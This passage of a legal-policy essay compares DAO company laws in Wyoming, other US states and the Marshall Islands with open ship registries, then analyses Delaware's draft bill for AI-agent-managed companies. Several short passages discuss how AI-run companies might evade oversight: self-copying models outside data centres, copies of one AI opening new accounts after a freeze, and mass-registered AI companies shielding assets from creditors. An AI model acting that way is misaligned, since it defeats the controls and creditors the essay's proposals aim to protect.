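Privacy concerns explain some of the reluctance to form DAO LLCs. Garrett Sutton, whose firm forms companies, wrote that it had not set up a single DAO LLC because clients preferred to keep their operating agreements confidential. Sutton illustrates the concern in *The Wyoming DAO LLC* with an imaginary plumbing business whose rivals can read its internal rules online. Tax is another likely obstacle. The United States normally taxes an LLC with several members as a partnership, which must report each member's share of the income every year. A DAO can't do this if its members are anonymous wallet addresses. A Wyoming charter also can't settle whether a DAO's tokens are securities, because that is a question of federal law.

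Many groups want no charter at all. According to Blaszczyk, some of them believe that no state could enforce a judgment against a DAO. Registration also makes a company answerable to a particular office. In June 2026 one Wyoming company, American CryptoFed (2026), complained to the Select Committee about five alleged due-process violations and asked for legislation to restrain the Secretary of State's office.

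### The 2024 form for nonprofit groups

In March 2024 Wyoming created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, for groups too large and scattered to work as an LLC. A DUNA needs at least 100 members who have agreed to pursue a common nonprofit purpose, and they can show their agreement by conduct alone. The *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) lets a DUNA own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Members and administrators are not liable for its debts merely because of their position.

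Although a DUNA is a nonprofit, it can run a profitable business if it spends the profits on its common purpose or sets them aside for it. It can't pay dividends. It can pay people reasonable amounts for their work, including for voting, and can buy back membership interests if its rules allow. An exchange run by token holders could therefore charge trading fees and use them to pay programmers, but it couldn't divide the fees among the holders.

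A group doesn't have to register its DUNA, so a DUNA is not a chartered company in the usual sense. The group may file the name of an agent to receive legal papers, for $5. The act requires no list of members and no administrator, and it allows a group to govern itself wholly through smart contracts, including ones that nobody can change. Unlike a DAO LLC, a DUNA doesn't need a natural person to control it, and in that respect it gives software more freedom, provided the group has the required 100 members. The act limits membership to people and legal entities, so an AI agent could not be a member, but a company that an AI agent ran could be.

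Three founders could reach the 100-member threshold by handing out voting tokens to 97 acquaintances. Because a DUNA need not keep a member list, outsiders would struggle to check the number, but the founders would also struggle to prove it if a creditor challenged them.

For a small nonprofit group, the 100-member threshold may matter less than it seems. The Wyoming Legislature (2026) amended the act so that a DUNA that falls below 100 members automatically becomes an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association, unless its own rules provide otherwise. Wyoming law also shields members of those associations from liability. Small groups that want to share profits are left out, but they can still form an LLC.

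Some well-known DAOs have adopted the DUNA, while none adopted the DAO LLC in its first year. Nouns DAO, which auctions digital artworks and votes on how to spend the proceeds, described its move to a DUNA in a letter to the Select Committee, *Public Comment on Amendments to the Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association* (2025). Later in 2025, token holders of Uniswap, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges run by smart contracts, voted to set up a DUNA too. DUNAs don't have to register, so the state's records don't give a full count.

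### The copies in other states

Vermont acted before Wyoming, creating a "blockchain-based" LLC in 2018. Stinson's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Laws Across the US* notes that such a company must state how decentralized it is and which participants have management rights. Other states later followed Wyoming by two different routes.

In April 2022, Tennessee's governor signed a law that largely follows Wyoming's original text, according to a post on LexBlog. Wyoming had dropped the choice between management by members and management by code a month earlier, but Tennessee kept it, as the law firm Proskauer explains in *Part II: With New DAO Law on the Books, Utah Joins Race*.

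Utah and New Hampshire based their laws on a model law by the Coalition of Automated Legal Applications (COALA), a group of lawyers and technologists. The model law treats a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) as a new kind of entity rather than a type of LLC (Nord, 2023, *Comparison of Utah, New Hampshire, and Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Legislation*).

| State | Form | Year | Main difference |
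|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Blockchain-based LLC | 2018 | Company must describe its degree of decentralization |
| Wyoming | DAO LLC | 2021, amended 2022 | Human control required since 2022 |
| Wyoming | DUNA | 2024, amended 2026 | At least 100 members, no dividends |
| Tennessee | Decentralized organization LLC | 2022 | Keeps the choice of management by smart contract |
| Utah | Limited liability DAO | Passed 2023, in force 2024 | One named founder, with privacy for other participants |
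| New Hampshire | Separate entity based on the COALA model | Bill in committee in May 2023 | Public transparency as the main safeguard |

Blaszczyk records that an Ohio bill modelled on Wyoming's DAO LLC never left its House committee, and that New Jersey's first attempt failed the same way. *Qué es una DAO y cuáles son sus dos antecedentes globales* (Medina, August 2026) names Wyoming and the Cayman Islands as the main precedents for a company-law bill in Argentina's Senate.

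### Fees, imitation or lobbying

The revenue is too small to be the main reason Wyoming passed such laws, although LoPucki's account of charter competition would lead us to expect states to pass them for the money. At the $60 minimum, Wyoming's 472 DAOs would pay about $28,000 a year in total. Their registration fees would have come to $47,200 over nearly four years. A DUNA might pay the state $5 or nothing.

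Wyoming competes with Delaware for ordinary companies. *Could a business court help Wyoming be the new Delaware?* (Merzbach, 2026) lists low taxes, the cryptocurrency industry and the chancery court among the state's attractions. The DAO laws may mainly advertise Wyoming's larger business of registering companies, along with the banks and law firms that serve crypto companies. When the first bill appeared, The Block's *Wyoming lawmakers propose letting DAOs officially register in the state* (2021) reported that demand for it was unclear but that more crypto firms were setting up banking services in the state. Backers of Tennessee's DAO law said openly that they wanted their state to become "the Delaware of DAOs".

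Lobbying explains the content of the laws better than fees do. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) finds that The LAO strongly influenced the 2021 law, which made "LAO" one of the three labels that a Wyoming DAO may use. The industry was more involved in the DUNA. Fortune (2024) reported support for the bill from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is also a major investor in Uniswap. The Crypto Council for Innovation (2024), an industry alliance, wrote to legislators in favour of the bill.

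People who would use the DUNA supplied much of its design. Two years before the bill passed, David Kerr of the consulting firm Cowrie wrote a legal framework for DAOs with a16z's general counsel, Miles Jennings. In May 2025 Kerr gave the Select Committee a list of proposed changes to the new act, and the committee put him in a working group to review amendments. The legislature passed amendments the following year. This lobbying was open and fairly ordinary, and the committee also had its own reasons to act. Rothfuss told Fortune that Wyoming could work out good policies while the federal government was deadlocked.

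Imitation explains the spread to other states better than any measured demand. Tennessee copied Wyoming before it could have known whether the form would attract anyone, and at last count it had fewer than five registrations. Blaszczyk concludes that there is no race to the bottom, because the DAO forms are stricter than the ordinary LLC and founders looking for lax rules have no reason to choose them. That is convincing about the DAO forms, but it is a weak answer to LoPucki, who worried that ordinary LLC law already requires almost nothing, a point Blaszczyk accepts. Even if every state repealed its DAO law, a small group could still pair its code with an ordinary LLC.

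Federal disclosure rules seem to have mattered more to these companies than differences between the states. Crossman reported a rise in dissolutions of Wyoming DAOs at the end of 2024, and thought the likely cause was uncertainty over the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 law requiring companies to disclose their owners. The act had already influenced the design of the DUNA. In Decential's *Wyoming State Senate Minority Leader Chris Rothfuss Shares How the DUNA Bill Came to Pass*, Rothfuss pointed out that the act covered DAO LLCs. Jennings and Kerr promoted the DUNA as protecting members' privacy "from the federal government", in a passage reproduced in the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act*. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025, and by May Crossman reported that new DAO registrations had begun to rise again.

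## The Marshall Islands: DAO companies and the ship registry

A company chartered in Wyoming is still subject to US federal law. The Marshall Islands, a sovereign Pacific country of about 42,000 people, has sold a charter designed for DAOs since 2022. An early press release, which CoinDesk (2022) summarized, advertised freedom from US federal law together with access to the US postal service. But a company that sells to Americans has to follow American law wherever it is registered. The country already ran a similar business with ships. For more than thirty years it has registered foreign-owned ships that rarely or never visit, and its ship registry is now among the three largest in the world by tonnage.

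### From a nonprofit statute to the DAO Act

The DAO law grew out of a plan for a national currency. In February 2018 the Marshall Islands passed a law to issue a cryptocurrency, the Sovereign, as legal tender alongside the US dollar. Adam Miller, a US-based entrepreneur, helped press for it. The currency never launched, but in Blockworks' *The Marshall Islands Wants Money-making DAOs To Call It Home* Miller traced the idea of a home for DAOs to that campaign. He and Bobby Muller, a former chief secretary of the government, later founded MIDAO, a company in the capital, Majuro.

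The Marshall Islands began by amending its Non-Profit Entities Act in 2021 to let nonprofit DAOs register as LLCs. Winston & Strawn's *A New Frontier for DAOs' Legal Recognition* (2022) names Admiralty LLC as the first to do so, with MIDAO's help. Mark Lurie, chief executive of Shipyard Software, the company behind Admiralty, told CoinDesk that DAOs were like ships in international waters and that Shipyard had picked the Marshall Islands because ships register there. But the amended statute didn't define a DAO, and it didn't help groups that wanted to share profits.

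Parliament dealt with both problems on 25 November 2022 through the Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* (2022). The Act lets any person form a DAO LLC, for profit or not, with as few as one member. Much of its wording matches Wyoming's 2021 law, including the warning that members may have reduced rights and the default rule that they owe one another no fiduciary duties. Founders can also choose between a member-managed company and an "algorithmically managed" one, as Wyoming first allowed.

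Wyoming had dropped that choice eight months earlier and required human control instead. The Marshall Islands adopted both rules. A smart contract may manage the company, but the registrar can order the company to dissolve if a natural person no longer controls it. A company must also dissolve if all its members resign, so Bayern's memberless LLC would not work here either. Like Wyoming's law, the act doesn't specify how much control a person must have.

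If the written documents conflict with the smart contract, the documents prevail under the act, the reverse of Wyoming's rule. The attacker who drained The DAO could not have argued under this act that the code overrode a written limit on withdrawals.

### Names, deadlines and a single registered agent

A DAO LLC must report its beneficial owners to the registrar when it forms and every year after that. The report gives each owner's legal name, date of birth, address and passport number, and the address of every blockchain wallet the owner holds in connection with the DAO. The government's consolidated text of the *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* sets the threshold for beneficial ownership at 25% of the membership interests or votes. If nobody holds that much, the company names whoever has actual responsibility or control. The three programmers in Toronto, with a third each,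 would all have to be named, while a DAO with 5,000 small token holders might name only one person.

The company also needs a representative agent, who receives letters from the registrar and whose contact details appear on the DAO's public website or forum. The definition gives the agent no power over the company and no liability for what it does, though Hoel and Aguirre's accountable human would need both.

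Parliament amended the act on 22 September 2023. The *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (Amendment) Act, 2023* gives the registrar 30 days to approve a complete application. Registration had previously taken up to 60 days. The amendment exempts from securities law any voting token that carries no economic rights, and it taxes a for-profit DAO on its gross revenue. A DAO that keeps its records on a public blockchain, with explanations that people can read, does not need separate accounts or minutes.

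The amendment also lets a DAO LLC divide itself into "series", compartments with separate assets and debts, and requires no extra reporting for them. Ordinary DAOs use series for subgroups with their own budgets. A group of mass-registered AI companies, like the one in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, could use them to keep assets away from creditors without paying for a new registration each time.

The amendment removed the original act's penalty figures and left sanctions to regulations. Under the original act, anyone who lied about beneficial owners, or deliberately failed to report them, faced civil penalties of up to $500 a day, a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison.

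Every DAO has to hire MIDAO as its registered agent. The amendment that parliament passed left the agent to be named in regulations, but the consolidated text prints MIDAO's name and street address in the definition. MIDAO also helped to write the law. CoinDesk's *Marshall Islands Further Strengthen's Law That Made DAOs Legal Entities* (2023) names Miller and a member of parliament, David Paul, as the bill's two authors, and describes MIDAO as an extension of the registrar's office. The arrangement does have one advantage for a government that wants to control the trade, since it has only one firm to supervise.

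Miller explained the country's interest in DAOs in Decential's *Adam Miller Says DAOs Are Like Ships*. The Marshall Islands has lived mainly on fishing and ship registration, he said, and it needs money for sea walls and land reclamation as the ocean rises. The finance minister, Bransen Wase, cited the country's experience of registering ships in a government statement that Island Times (2022) printed.

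### 196 companies and little supervision

By October 2023 the Marshall Islands had incorporated almost 100 DAOs. The International Monetary Fund's regular review of the economy, *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), counted 142 in operation in October 2024 and 196 in August 2025, the most recent figure. That is growth of 38% in ten months. Wyoming had more than twice as many, but its total had barely changed in three years.

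At first the duty to name owners was mostly neither followed nor enforced. In late 2023 a team from the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), a regional body that evaluates countries against FATF's standards, visited Majuro. APG's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024) reports that MIDAO was not obtaining beneficial-owner information when it formed and managed DAOs, a year after the act had required the reports. The attorney-general's office, the official registrar, had taken no enforcement action against any DAO. Some DAOs were running unsupervised cryptocurrency services, and MIDAO came under anti-money-laundering rules only as the visit ended.

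This supports LoPucki's premise that governments cannot tell who controls the entities they charter, at least where the registry is small and busy. The law was stricter than Wyoming's, which requires no such report from a DAO LLC, but the attorney-general's office lacked the staff to apply it. The evaluation may no longer reflect MIDAO's practice, but in 2025 the IMF still judged oversight of DAOs insufficient, partly because officials had a limited understanding of beneficial ownership.

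### What larger powers can withhold

Few havens depend as heavily on one larger country as the Marshall Islands does. Under the Compact of Free Association, the United States defends the country, funds much of its government and runs a missile-testing base on Kwajalein atoll. The current terms provide $2.3 billion over 20 years, an average of $115 million a year, which is about two-fifths of the country's economic output in 2024. That year, the government received more from grants than from its own taxes and fees.

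The country uses the US dollar as its currency. A local bank needs an account at an American bank, called a correspondent relationship, to send and receive dollars abroad. Only one domestic bank still has one. CoinDesk's *IMF Advises Against Crypto as Legal Tender in Marshall Islands Report* (2018) described this relationship as at risk because American banks had tightened their checks on customers. It has lasted at least seven years since then. Losing it would hurt importers and families who receive money from relatives abroad, as well as the DAOs. The government is therefore exposing the whole economy to some risk for the sake of a couple of hundred companies.

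The IMF has objected to three of the country's digital plans. In 2018 it advised against the national cryptocurrency, and parliament repealed the law authorizing it in August 2025, long after the project had stalled. In 2023 the IMF recommended halting new DAO registrations until the government could supervise DAOs, but the government never did so. Central Banking's *IMF repeats warning on Marshall Islands’ fintech plans* reported that the DAO Act was the IMF staff's main worry. In 2025 the IMF told the government not to sell a digital government bond, USDM1, to investors worldwide.

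The government went ahead with the bond. On 2 December 2026 it announced that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had declared the registration effective, according to *マーシャル諸島、利付の米国債担保オンチェーン国債USDM1のSEC登録が有効と発表* (2026), a report on the Japanese financial news site FinWave Japan. New York law governs the bond, short-term US Treasury bills held in the United States back it, and the Marshall Islands has waived its immunity from lawsuits over it. Going ahead defied advice from the international lenders in Washington, but it also put the country further under American jurisdiction. This suggests that the government gives the lenders' advice less weight than what American regulators will accept.

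### Eight months on the European blacklist

On 14 February 2023, the European Union added the Marshall Islands to its list of countries that it considers uncooperative on tax. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, the stated reasons included that the country was "attracting profits without real economic activity". EU members can respond to a listing by denying tax deductions or withholding tax on payments to companies in the listed country.

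The dispute was about economic substance requirements, which oblige a company that books certain kinds of income in the country to have staff, premises and spending there, or to show that it pays tax elsewhere. The Marshall Islands had such rules but, in the EU's view, did not enforce them. Member states' officials reviewed the country's enforcement again on 3 October and approved it, according to the registrar's statement in The Maritime Executive's *Marshall Islands Removed from EU List of Non-Cooperative Jurisdictions* (2023). Two weeks later the EU took the Marshall Islands off the list. The same update added Antigua and Barbuda, Belize and Seychelles (Pingen, *Change in EU List of Non-Cooperative Jurisdictions for Tax Purposes*, 2023).

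It was the country's third spell on the list, after short ones in 2017–18 and 2019. Each time it satisfied the EU within months and kept its register of offshore companies. It has since amended its law on the automatic exchange of bank-account information to match international standards, through the *Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information (Amendment) Act, 2024*. The Marshall Islands Journal's *Finance meets with OECD* describes a trip by officials to Paris to defend their record on that exchange. The Marshall Islands Corporate Registry's *Jurisdiction Comparison* (2025) now uses compliance as a selling point, rating the country against its rivals and noting that the EU blacklisted Panama in 2020.

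The EU's complaint did not concern DAOs. On 22 September 2023, while the country was still on the blacklist and eleven days before the decisive review, parliament passed the amendment that sped up DAO registration. The threat of a penalty led the country to change only what the EU had complained about.

### Open ship registries and the "genuine link"

The older ship registry business works much like MIDAO's. A private firm, the Trust Company of the Marshall Islands, is both the country's Maritime Administrator and the registrar of its offshore companies. Miller told Decential that some 70,000 shipping companies are registered in the Marshall Islands, about 50 of them traded on American stock exchanges.

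A merchant ship needs a nationality, which it gets by registering in a country and flying that country's flag. The flag state's law applies on board, and on the high seas that state has almost exclusive authority over the ship. Traditional registries accept only ships with owners or crews from their own country, while open registries accept ships from anywhere, let owners hire crews wherever wages are low, and usually charge fees by tonnage instead of taxing profits. American owners began moving ships to Panama's flag in the 1920s, and Liberia opened its registry in 1948. At the start of 2024, Liberia had about 17% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, Panama about 16% and the Marshall Islands about 13%, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

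American law helped these registries through a rule resembling the internal affairs doctrine. In *McCulloch v. Sociedad Nacional* (1963), American unions wanted to represent the Honduran crews of Honduran-flagged ships owned by a subsidiary of the United Fruit Company. The US Supreme Court refused to apply American labour-relations law because the law of the flag state ordinarily governs a ship's internal affairs.

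Seafarers' unions have campaigned against open registries since 1948. Many governments agreed with them in principle, and the 1958 Convention on the High Seas required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea repeated the phrase, but neither convention defined it. In the *Saiga* case (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties better, and that other countries cannot use it to challenge a registration.

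Developing countries tried to define the phrase more precisely. They believed that open registries were keeping them out of the shipping business, and they pressed for a treaty through UNCTAD. The UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships (1986) would have made each flag state require a share of either ownership or crew from its own nationals, and an owner or representative within its jurisdiction who could answer for the ship. To take effect, the treaty needed 40 countries with a quarter of the world's shipping tonnage. About 15 have joined, and it has never come into force.

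The countries that could have closed the registries were not motivated enough to do so, because their own shipowners and cargo companies saved money by using foreign flags. The US government also expected that in a war it could call on American-owned ships registered in Liberia and Panama.

### How control moved to the harbour

Coastal countries still had to deal with unsafe ships. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. France had no say over Liberia's registry, but a country has full authority over any ship in its ports. In January 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which they coordinate inspections of foreign ships.

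An inspector boards the ship, checks its certificates and looks for visible faults. If there are clear grounds for suspicion, the inspector checks in detail whether the ship complies with the international treaties on safety, pollution and working conditions. A ship with serious defects stays in port, losing money every day, until the owner repairs them. The result goes into a database that all the members share. Ships from countries that never signed the treaties get no better treatment, so an owner gains nothing by registering a ship in one of them.

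The Paris group also scores the flags themselves. Its long-standing method takes all inspections of a flag's ships over three years and assumes that a tolerable flag will have 7% of them end in detention. For a flag with N inspections, it works out a margin for chance:

margin = 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed 7% of the number of inspections by more than the margin, on the white list if they fall below 7% by more than the margin, and on the grey list otherwise. With 1,000 inspections, the expected number of detentions is 70 and the margin is about 14, so a flag with 56 or fewer goes on the white list and a flag with 84 or more goes on the black list. A small registry with 50 inspections must have no detentions to reach the white list.

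These lists affect every ship under the flag. Inspectors check ships from badly rated registries more often, and a ship under a black-listed flag can lose access to the region's ports after three detentions in three years. Each bad ship therefore causes delays and expense for a registry's other customers, which gives the registry a reason to turn it away. Other regions copied the system. The Marshall Islands has been on the Paris white list for many years and advertises this.

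Registries continued to compete, but stricter safety rules began to give them an advantage. Looser rules remained an advantage on matters that port inspectors do not check. Owners can still avoid tax at home and remain hard to identify, and APG found no controls on nominee directors or shareholders in the country's offshore companies.

### Tankers that avoid the inspectors

Port inspections do little to constrain ships that can avoid well-run ports. After Western governments restricted Russia's oil trade in 2022, hundreds of old tankers began carrying sanctioned oil. Many use obscure insurers, switch off their tracking signals and transfer cargo between ships at sea. By the end of 2025 the EU had sanctioned nearly 600 ships.

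The largest registries mostly cooperated with the sanctions. In 2019 the Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama agreed to share the names of ships that they expelled or refused over sanctions, and APG says the Marshall Islands' registrar has well-developed screening. The tankers moved to smaller registries such as Gabon's. When those came under pressure too, some owners claimed flags they had no right to use. In April 2025 Estonia detained a tanker called *Kiwala* because it had no valid flag. The ship later sailed on, and French forces boarded it in September, when it was named *Boracay* and its claim to be registered in Benin was disputed.

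A ship that flies a false flag loses its legal protection. It has no flag state to object on its behalf, and the law of the sea lets any country's warship stop and board it. Members of a DAO without a charter are similarly exposed. Governments have also acted against registry operators. In July 2025, the EU sanctioned the private company that ran Gabon's ship registry from the United Arab Emirates. MIDAO would be just as easy to target, and no DAO could register in the Marshall Islands without it.

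### What would serve as a port for software

A major power could treat the DAO registry like a banned product and press the Marshall Islands to abolish it, or it could tolerate the registry and check the companies wherever they do business, as it does with ships. Abolition is possible because the country depends on the United States. If the United States threatened the compact money or the last correspondent account, the registry would probably close within weeks. The DAOs would have fewer defenders than the shipowners had, because no large industry relies on them.

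So far nobody has made that threat, and closing the registry would achieve little because DAOs could go to Wyoming, use an ordinary LLC, or register in the Bahamas, where the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *DAO Act* (2026) created a DAO register in March 2026. (The Bahamian act does provide for a "designated natural person" where the party responsible for a DAO is itself a company.) Shipowners could also switch registries, which helped to push governments towards policing ships in port. The DAO registry will probably follow the ship registry's pattern as long as it stays small and its companies cause no serious harm.

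That pattern depends on there being a harbour, where a ship has to dock to earn money. Miller told Decential that DAOs, like ships, live "everywhere and nowhere at the same time". For a company that exists as software, the closest equivalent to docking is converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money, when it has to pass the identity checks of a bank or exchange. A company that pays only in tokens can delay those checks, as the sanctioned tankers delay docking by trading at sea.

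Computing power is another possible check on AI-run companies. An AI-run company has to run its model somewhere, and Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, would stop working if its model's developer closed the account. This check is weaker for companies that use openly published models on rented or privately owned machines. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites October 2026 research by Anthropic on whether AI models could copy themselves without access to a data centre.

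The same paper proposes a system closer to port inspection. It would have every AI agent registered to an identified person or company, and it argues that organizations should deal only with registered agents. Suppliers, payment firms and other companies' software would enforce this by refusing unregistered agents. The system could work without the consent of the Marshall Islands or any other registry. But it would need enough large firms to take part, just as the Paris system needed most of Europe's ports. Otherwise, unregistered agents would trade with the firms that stayed out.

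Even a well-run legal haven would have trouble identifying the software behind its companies. A seagoing merchant ship keeps the same identification number for life, whatever its name or flag, so investigators could tell that the *Boracay* was the *Kiwala*. Software has no equivalent, so a bank that had frozen one AI-run company's account might not recognize a copy of the same AI applying for an account on behalf of another company.

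## Delaware's proposed company managed by an AI agent

Wyoming and the Marshall Islands both require a human to keep control of a company registered as a DAO. Delaware officials have drafted a bill for a company whose manager must be an AI agent. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a new kind of entity called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). It would test the AIC for 30 months in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which firms can operate without some of the usual rules.

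The project began with a legislative resolution in July 2025. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, reported that Delaware's AI Commission would draft the legislation by January 2026. It quoted State Senator Stephanie Hansen, a commission member, as saying the work would put Delaware "ahead of other states". According to Government Technology, the commission's chair named corporate governance as the first field for a trial because so many corporations are incorporated in Delaware.

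### The agent and the member

The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". Luna, the manager of Andon Market, would probably fit this definition. The agent runs the AIC's business and can bind the company to contracts. It must document every action in a signed record, and the company's operating agreement must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training.

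Each AIC has exactly one member, who owns it. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) described the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity, but the agent would own nothing. The member chooses the agent, can retrain or replace it, can take profits out, and can dissolve the company at any time. If the agent permanently stops working, the member must run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, so Bayern's memberless company could not take this form.

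The draft also gives the agent less power than some of the publicity suggests. Only the member may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce the company's rights, although John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft's main author, told the local news site Spotlight Delaware (2026) that an agent could file and defend lawsuits.

An individual can be a member, but the trial accepts applications only from entities organized in Delaware. The three programmers in Toronto would therefore have to form an ordinary Delaware LLC, which would apply and then own the AIC. A participant may test its AIC only with counterparties, and the draft's definition of a counterparty also leaves out individuals. Read literally, this would exclude a shop like Andon Market, which sells to walk-in customers. That may be a drafting mistake, because the draft also keeps consumer-protection law in force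 during the trial.

### Capital, knowledge and intent

The member must put in enough money at the start to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", and must keep it so. An AIC meets this standard if all five of these conditions hold:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has enough capital for the businesses it is in.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets exceed its total liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. Liabilities include contingent ones, such as a pending lawsuit that it might lose.
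5. Its cash and cash equivalents are at least equal to the minimum capital amount.

The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If the minimum were $50,000, an AIC with debts of $100,000 would need more than $150,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash or its equivalent. An AIC may not pay profits to its member if it would fail the test afterwards.

Cash here means money or an unrestricted bank balance, and cash equivalents include only securities that mature within three months. Cryptocurrency probably wouldn't count, so an AIC would need an account with a bank or a broker, which would check who owned the company. Governor Matt Meyer had seemed open to something looser. When Mark Cuban posted in April that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady value), Meyer replied "On it!"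 and linked to the sandbox project.

The draft also addresses a problem Hoel and Aguirre raised, how to prove what a company intended when no employee made the decision. A court would presume that the AIC knew any fact the agent possessed or could derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

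For an agent built on a large language model, the first presumption is very broad. Suppose an AIC sells a factory two cleaning chemicals that give off a toxic gas when mixed. A human sales manager might not have known about the reaction, but almost any current model could work it out, so the AIC would have to show that it did not know. The draft doesn't explain how an AIC could rebut the presumption. The agent's signed records would be the natural evidence, and under the trial's rules, records include all of the agent's inputs and outputs.

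Both presumptions apply to the AIC and its agent, not to the member. A human owner who never looked at the sales could still truthfully say they knew nothing about the chemicals.

### When a loss exceeds the company's capital

As in an LLC, the AIC alone is normally responsible for its debts. If it had adequate capital when the harm occurred, a claimant can't hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent. Even then, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft counts a violation as willful even if the violator only should have known that the conduct was illegal, which is broader than the usual meaning.

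None of these exceptions covers an honest mistake by the agent. Suppose the Toronto programmers' LLC puts $200,000 into an AIC that buys components for small manufacturers. The minimum capital is $50,000, the AIC has no debts, and it passes the test. Its agent then orders the wrong valve for a medical pump maker, which loses $1 million.

If the programmers had run the same business through an ordinary LLC, the pump maker could have collected the LLC's $200,000 but would have had to bear the other $800,000 itself. It could have recovered more only in special circumstances, such as if a founder had given a guarantee or a court had set aside the LLC's limited liability.

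The AIC would also pay its $200,000 first. But a $1 million debt would leave it inadequately capitalized, and the draft obliges the member to make further contributions "as necessary" to correct this. The AIC would need more than $1,050,000 in assets to pass the capitalization test again, so the member would owe it slightly over $850,000. A creditor may enforce this obligation on the AIC's behalf. On this reading, the pump maker could recover its whole loss, and limited liability would give the member very little protection.

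| Business form | Company pays | Member pays the pump maker | Pump maker's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC | $200,000 | Nothing | $800,000 |
| AIC whose member has ample funds | $200,000 | $800,000 | Nothing |
| AIC whose member is an LLC holding $20,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $780,000 |

The drafters may not have intended this. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive to join the trial and compared it to that of "any limited liability company". Under another section of the draft, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. A court could reconcile the two provisions by holding that the member must provide capital for the risks of the business in advance but need not cover a loss afterwards. The pump maker would then be no better off than with an ordinary LLC. But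 the clause that lets creditors demand contributions is more specific, and it would have little purpose if members never had to pay after a loss.

The problem in the last row of the table is worse for injured outsiders, because it arises even on the reading that favours them. Every member in the trial would itself be an entity, so the people behind it would usually have limited liability too. An applicant must prove adequate capital when it applies, but the draft has no continuing test for the member's own funds. The programmers could leave almost nothing in their LLC, although courts can sometimes recover money that owners have moved out to avoid paying creditors. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it. Compulsory insurance would protect the pump maker better than a claim against an LLC with $20,000.

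### Registered agents and chains of ownership

A registered agent would have to meet more requirements to represent an AIC than to represent an ordinary company. Only a firm that already represents more than 50 entities other than AICs could represent an AIC. It would also need a Delaware business licence and a real office in the state, with a human officer or manager generally present during business hours. A mail-forwarding service or virtual office wouldn't qualify. These rules would stop a group of AICs from setting up their own registered agent and would favour the large firms that already dominate the trade.

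The registered agent must keep contact details for a named human, the member representative, and follow any identity-verification rules that the Secretary of State issues. By accepting the role, the member representative agrees to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts in cases about the AIC. The member representative is closer to Hoel and Aguirre's accountable human than the Marshall Islands' representative agent is, because the member representative can act for the company's owner, but isn't liable for the company's debts.

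The certificate that creates an AIC would name its member, and the state would publish that name. If the member is an LLC, the public would learn only the LLC's name.

The draft also bars one AIC from being the member of another. This prevents two AICs from directly owning each other, as the LLCs do in Bayern's scheme, but they could still do so indirectly. An AIC could own an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC, and the second AIC could own another LLC that owns the first AIC. The draft's wording on membership doesn't rule out such a loop. The committee that runs the trial would probably notice it, but if Delaware later offered AICs without case-by-case approval, it would need to extend the ban to indirect ownership.

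### Thirty months under a committee

Delaware grants an ordinary charter to anyone who files the right papers and pays the fee, but an AIC would need the committee's permission. An applicant would have to describe its business, the risks to outsiders and how it would wind down the test, and disclose any criminal convictions of its key staff. The committee would normally decide within 30 days, and rejected applicants could not appeal to a court.

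The committee would have ten voting members. The Secretary of State would chair it and appoint two other members. The governor would appoint two Delaware lawyers and two people with experience in AI. The Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission would hold the remaining seats or send delegates. Four legislators would attend without a vote. The Chief Justice's seat is awkward because disputes about AICs would go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and appeals from that court go to the Supreme Court.

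Applicants can ask the committee to waive any Delaware statute, regulation or licensing requirement for the length of the test. The agency responsible for a rule can refuse, and the committee must accept its decision. Criminal law, consumer-protection law and liability for civil damages stay in force. Nobody seems to know what applicants will ask for. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the group that studied the plan, told Spotlight Delaware, "We'll find out when people apply". A waiver would not affect federal law or other states' rules.

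Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must give it the name and registration number of the participant behind the company. It must also disclose that:

- the participant and the AIC have a liability shield,
- Delaware does not endorse the business,
- the test is temporary, with an exact expected end date,
- the counterparty can complain to the Secretary of State's office or the Attorney General, and
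- by going ahead, the counterparty agrees to settle any dispute in the Court of Chancery.

A small supplier in another state would have to sue in Delaware, before a court that sits without a jury, and that could be costly.

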